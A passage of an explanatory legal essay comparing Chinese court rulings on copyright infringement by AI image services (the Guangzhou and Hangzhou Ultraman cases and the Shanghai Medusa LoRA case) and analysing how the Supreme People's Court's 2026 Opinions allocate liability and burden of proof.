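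Tab had started filtering keywords after SCLA sued, but some related prompts still produced Ultraman. The court ordered Tab to stop the infringement by improving its filters until users who entered Ultraman-related prompts in the normal way could no longer get an infringing picture. Because the order is limited to normal use, Tab does not have to block every determined user who describes the character without naming him.

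SCLA also wanted Ultraman removed from the training data. The court refused because Tab had not trained the model. The firm that had trained it was not a defendant, so the judgment left the model unchanged. If other services rented the same model, SCLA would need a filter on each of them or a separate case against the developer.

Tab owed compensation only if it was at fault, and the court found that it had failed to take three precautions. It had no channel for complaints, did not warn users against infringing copyright, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. Xinmin Weekly reports that the court found Tab had breached both the Interim Measures and the rules on deep synthesis. The court thus used regulatory duties as evidence of what a careful company would do. SCLA had claimed 300,000 yuan, including its costs, and received 10,000.

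These omissions are only loosely connected to the harm. A complaints channel would have let SCLA object sooner, and a label might help an owner trace a copy. But a warning and a label would not have stopped the site from drawing Ultraman when someone typed his name. A filter on the names of very famous characters would have, and Tab installed an imperfect one once it was in court. The missing filter would have been a better reason for finding Tab careless, and a ruling on that ground would have given other companies a clearer idea of what to do before anyone complains.

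The court awarded SCLA 10,000 yuan, a thirtieth of its claim. It gave Tab credit for the steps it took after SCLA sued, and it did not want to burden a young industry too heavily. Foerg (2024), in *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*, connects the reduced damages with AI's strategic importance. Xu Wei, whose article on damages cites the judgment, expects courts to set most awards against AI providers at their discretion or within statutory limits, because neither the victim's loss nor the provider's profit is easy to calculate. The Guangzhou court faced this difficulty, since nobody could say how many licensed pictures SCLA had failed to sell. But 10,000 yuan may not cover the cost of suing, and a company could reasonably decide to wait for a lawsuit before spending money on filters.

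The court did not rely on the notice rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, read the judgment as a finding of direct infringement. On that reading, the pictures were Tab's own copies, and Tab could not argue in its defence that a user had asked for them.

Xue's theory leads to the same conclusion. Tab took payment and delivered the picture itself, which makes it more like a taxi firm than a platform for independent drivers. Its use of an outside model complicates the comparison, but a taxi firm that leases its cars still supplies the ride. Xue also argues that a company's duties should extend only as far as its control. This fits both of the court's decisions on remedies, since Tab could filter prompts and pictures but could not retrain the model. The theory is less helpful on damages, because his proposal for insurance funds includes no method for valuing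 a rights holder's loss.

### When users train the model

In the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases, users had trained the image model to generate the character by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method for training a small add-on to a large model. The large model stores what it has learned in grids of numbers. LoRA leaves those grids unchanged and trains a correction to each one, stored as two narrow grids that are multiplied together to give the full correction. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, two narrow grids with a width of eight need 16,000 numbers in total instead of a million. A user can therefore train an add-on from a few dozen pictures.

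This matters legally because the add-on is a separate file with an identifiable uploader. A rights holder can point to it and the platform can delete it, so the ordinary takedown procedure works much better than for a chatbot's answer.

Users of the Hangzhou platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained add-ons and published them for others to use. A Shanghai company with rights in the character sued the platform. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for the company, and the appeal court upheld the decision on 30 December 2024, according to Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*.

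The court found the platform liable for contributory infringement, which means knowingly or negligently helping another person to infringe. It did not treat the platform as the direct infringer because the platform had not chosen the pictures or trained the add-ons. Li and colleagues explain that the platform had constructive knowledge of what its users were training, meaning that it should have known, whether or not anyone there did. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan.

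The platform had displayed Ultraman pictures and add-ons in prominent places, including a section for well-known characters, and it earned money from the service. The Hangzhou result is a fairly small extension of the Supreme People's Court's existing rules on online distribution. Under those rules, a court may infer that a site should have known of an infringement if the site recommends popular films through charts or lists. A provider that profits directly from the works its users supply must also take more care.

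The Supreme People's Court later cited an Ultraman case about contributory infringement as an example of balancing the interests involved. According to Huanqiu's *最高法详解“奥特曼”图侵权案*, the court approved of keeping the provider's duty of care in proportion to its ability to manage information. It also approved of letting unfair competition claims against a generative AI service succeed only if the service acts dishonestly, disrupts the market and harms other businesses or consumers.

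The Shanghai case concerned Medusa, the heroine of *Battle Through the Heavens*, a web novel of 5.32 million Chinese characters that became an animated series. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports that a user surnamed Li captured just over twenty images of her from the animation, trained an add-on and published it after it passed the platform's automated review. Other users could then generate similar pictures by entering a prompt. The rights holder sued both Li and the AI company. A court in Shanghai's Jinshan district ordered Li to pay 30,000 yuan for the rights holder's losses and 20,000 for its enforcement costs, but did not hold the company liable.

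| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who taught the model the character | The outside firm that trained it | Users of the platform | One user, Li |
| The company's part | Sold pictures from a rented model | Hosted and displayed users' add-ons | Hosted an add-on that had passed automated review |
| Who was liable | The company | The company, for helping its users | Li |
| Award | 10,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan, including costs |

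The origin of the pictures explains why the Guangzhou case looks like direct infringement and the Hangzhou case does not, but it cannot explain the difference between Hangzhou and Shanghai, because users supplied the pictures in both. Fame does not explain the difference well either. Ultraman is better known worldwide, but many people working at a Chinese image platform would have recognised Medusa. The novel she appears in was the first on its site to pass 100 million clicks, and the animation topped Tencent Video's paid chart in the first half of 2025.

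A better explanation is what each platform had reason to notice and how it behaved. The Hangzhou platform had put the infringing material on display, while in Shanghai the add-on went through a machine check. The OECD describes prompt handling of complaints and warnings about infringement as increasingly important for such services. The Supreme People's Court's distribution rules also protect a provider that used reasonable and effective technical measures but still had difficulty finding the infringement. Running a machine check should not count as knowing about everything that passes through it, or platforms would be safer if they checked nothing. But a court should hesitate to call a check effective if it never compares uploads with famous characters.

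The outcome may have been easier to accept because the rights holder could recover damages from Li. Li's presence in the case should not affect the company's own liability, because a helper can be jointly liable with the person it helps.

In the add-on cases, a court that followed Xue would examine the platform's storage and production separately, as it would for a service with a public gallery. The platform stores a user's add-on file, but when another user enters a prompt, it also runs the add-on with its own large model and produces a new picture. Suppose other users generated 500 pictures of Medusa before anyone complained. If the company only stored Li's file, it would owe nothing for those pictures unless it should have known about the add-on. If it produced them, its liability would depend on whether it took enough care over its own output, for example by checking what a newly published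 add-on draws. The Shanghai company might win on both issues, but it would have more difficulty with the second.

### Whether an altered picture is an adaptation

The Guangzhou and Shanghai courts also disagreed about the right of adaptation. The Shanghai court found that Li had infringed the rights of reproduction and online distribution, but it rejected the adaptation claim because it considered neither the add-on nor the AI-generated pictures to be works in the legal sense. Adapting a work means creating a new work from it, so pictures that are not works cannot be adaptations. The Guangzhou court had found that the altered Ultraman pictures infringed the right of adaptation without first deciding whether they were works.

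Jiang and Wu, in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, criticise the Guangzhou court for avoiding that issue. They have a point, because the finding depends on it. The omission makes little practical difference in these cases, since an Ultraman with long hair still copies enough of the original to infringe the right of reproduction. It would matter more for a picture that borrows from a character but changes it heavily.

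Other decisions do not settle whether AI pictures can be copyright works. The Beijing Internet Court recognised one as a work in November 2023, according to Linklaters' *China: First AI output copyright infringement case*. Li and colleagues report that the same court rejected another claim in September 2025 because the claimant could not produce complete records of how the image was made, and that a court in Shanghai's Huangpu district treated an unstructured list of prompts as mere ideas. In the recent cases, the courts put more weight on proof of a person's creative choices than on the look of the picture.

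### What the 2026 Opinions settle

Covington's *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) listed three main copyright issues in China: whether AI output can be copyrighted, whether training a model can infringe copyright, and the position of service providers. Articles 12 to 16 of the Opinions deal with intellectual property, including patents and technology contracts, but give guidance on only the third issue.

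Under Article 12, nobody escapes liability merely because an AI generated the infringing picture. Li Jian, head of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, said that liability should match each party's control and duty of care. According to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), courts should consider the technology and business model, each party's role in generating the content, who fed in the relevant training data, what measures the parties took, and who profited.

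This list fits the earlier cases well. Tab sold the pictures, the Hangzhou platform profited from what its users supplied, and Li chose and uploaded the images of Medusa. But Article 12 does not rank the factors. If a platform earns a lot from an add-on but responds within an hour of a complaint, one judge could give more weight to the profit and another to the quick response. Article 7 is more predictable for personality rights because it ties the provider's liability to a failure to act after notice.

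Under the stricter rule for users, a user who knew or should have known of an earlier work and generates something substantially similar infringes unless an exception such as fair use applies. Li would clearly fall under this rule, having taken the images directly from the animation. A child who makes an Ultraman picture to look at privately might rely on the copyright exception for personal enjoyment, but the company that sold the picture could not.

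The Opinions also divide the burden of proof. A rights holder must first show that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. If the developer denies infringement, it must produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works, with scientific support if necessary. In Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则* (2026), Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, regards this as the most significant advance because it forces developers to open the "black box".

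The rule would have helped SCLA less than it first appears, because the duty to produce training evidence falls on the developer. SCLA had sued Tab, which rented its model and probably had no training records to disclose. A rights holder in that position now has a stronger reason to sue the developer as well, if it can identify the developer and bring it before a Chinese court.

Developers who release free open-source components have more protection. If they publicly explain what a component does and its safety risks, a court may find them not liable when someone else uses it to infringe. According to Yicai, the drafters reasoned that such developers earn nothing from the licence and usually cannot control later users. Xue's principle that duties should depend on control would support this exemption. The exemption would not protect a platform that takes a free model and sells pictures made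 with it.

While drafting the Opinions, the Supreme People's Court planned to clarify the originality of AI output and the legal status of training, according to Huanqiu. Li Jian said in September 2026 that views still differed too much, so the Opinions contain no rule on either. The conflict between Guangzhou and Shanghai over adaptation therefore remains.

Some of those consulted wanted to treat training on copyrighted works as fair use or as no infringement at all. According to Yicai, they argued that training resembles human learning, usually does not reproduce the works, and uses so many of them that licensing each one would be extremely expensive. Opponents replied that models sometimes do reproduce works or generate competing ones, that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that the current fair-use provisions do not allow an exception.

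The Ultraman pictures support the opponents on the first point, since a user needed only the character's name to get a copy. But the failure was at the output stage, where a filter can reduce copying without any change to the law on training. The cost of licensing is a stronger argument when applied to millions of scattered photographs than to Ultraman, whose owner already had a licensee in Shanghai.

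The gap also makes the new evidence rule risky for developers. To defend against a claim over a single picture, a developer may have to reveal that it trained on thousands of protected works. The rights holder could then bring a second claim over the training itself, and the Opinions contain no guidance on how to decide it.
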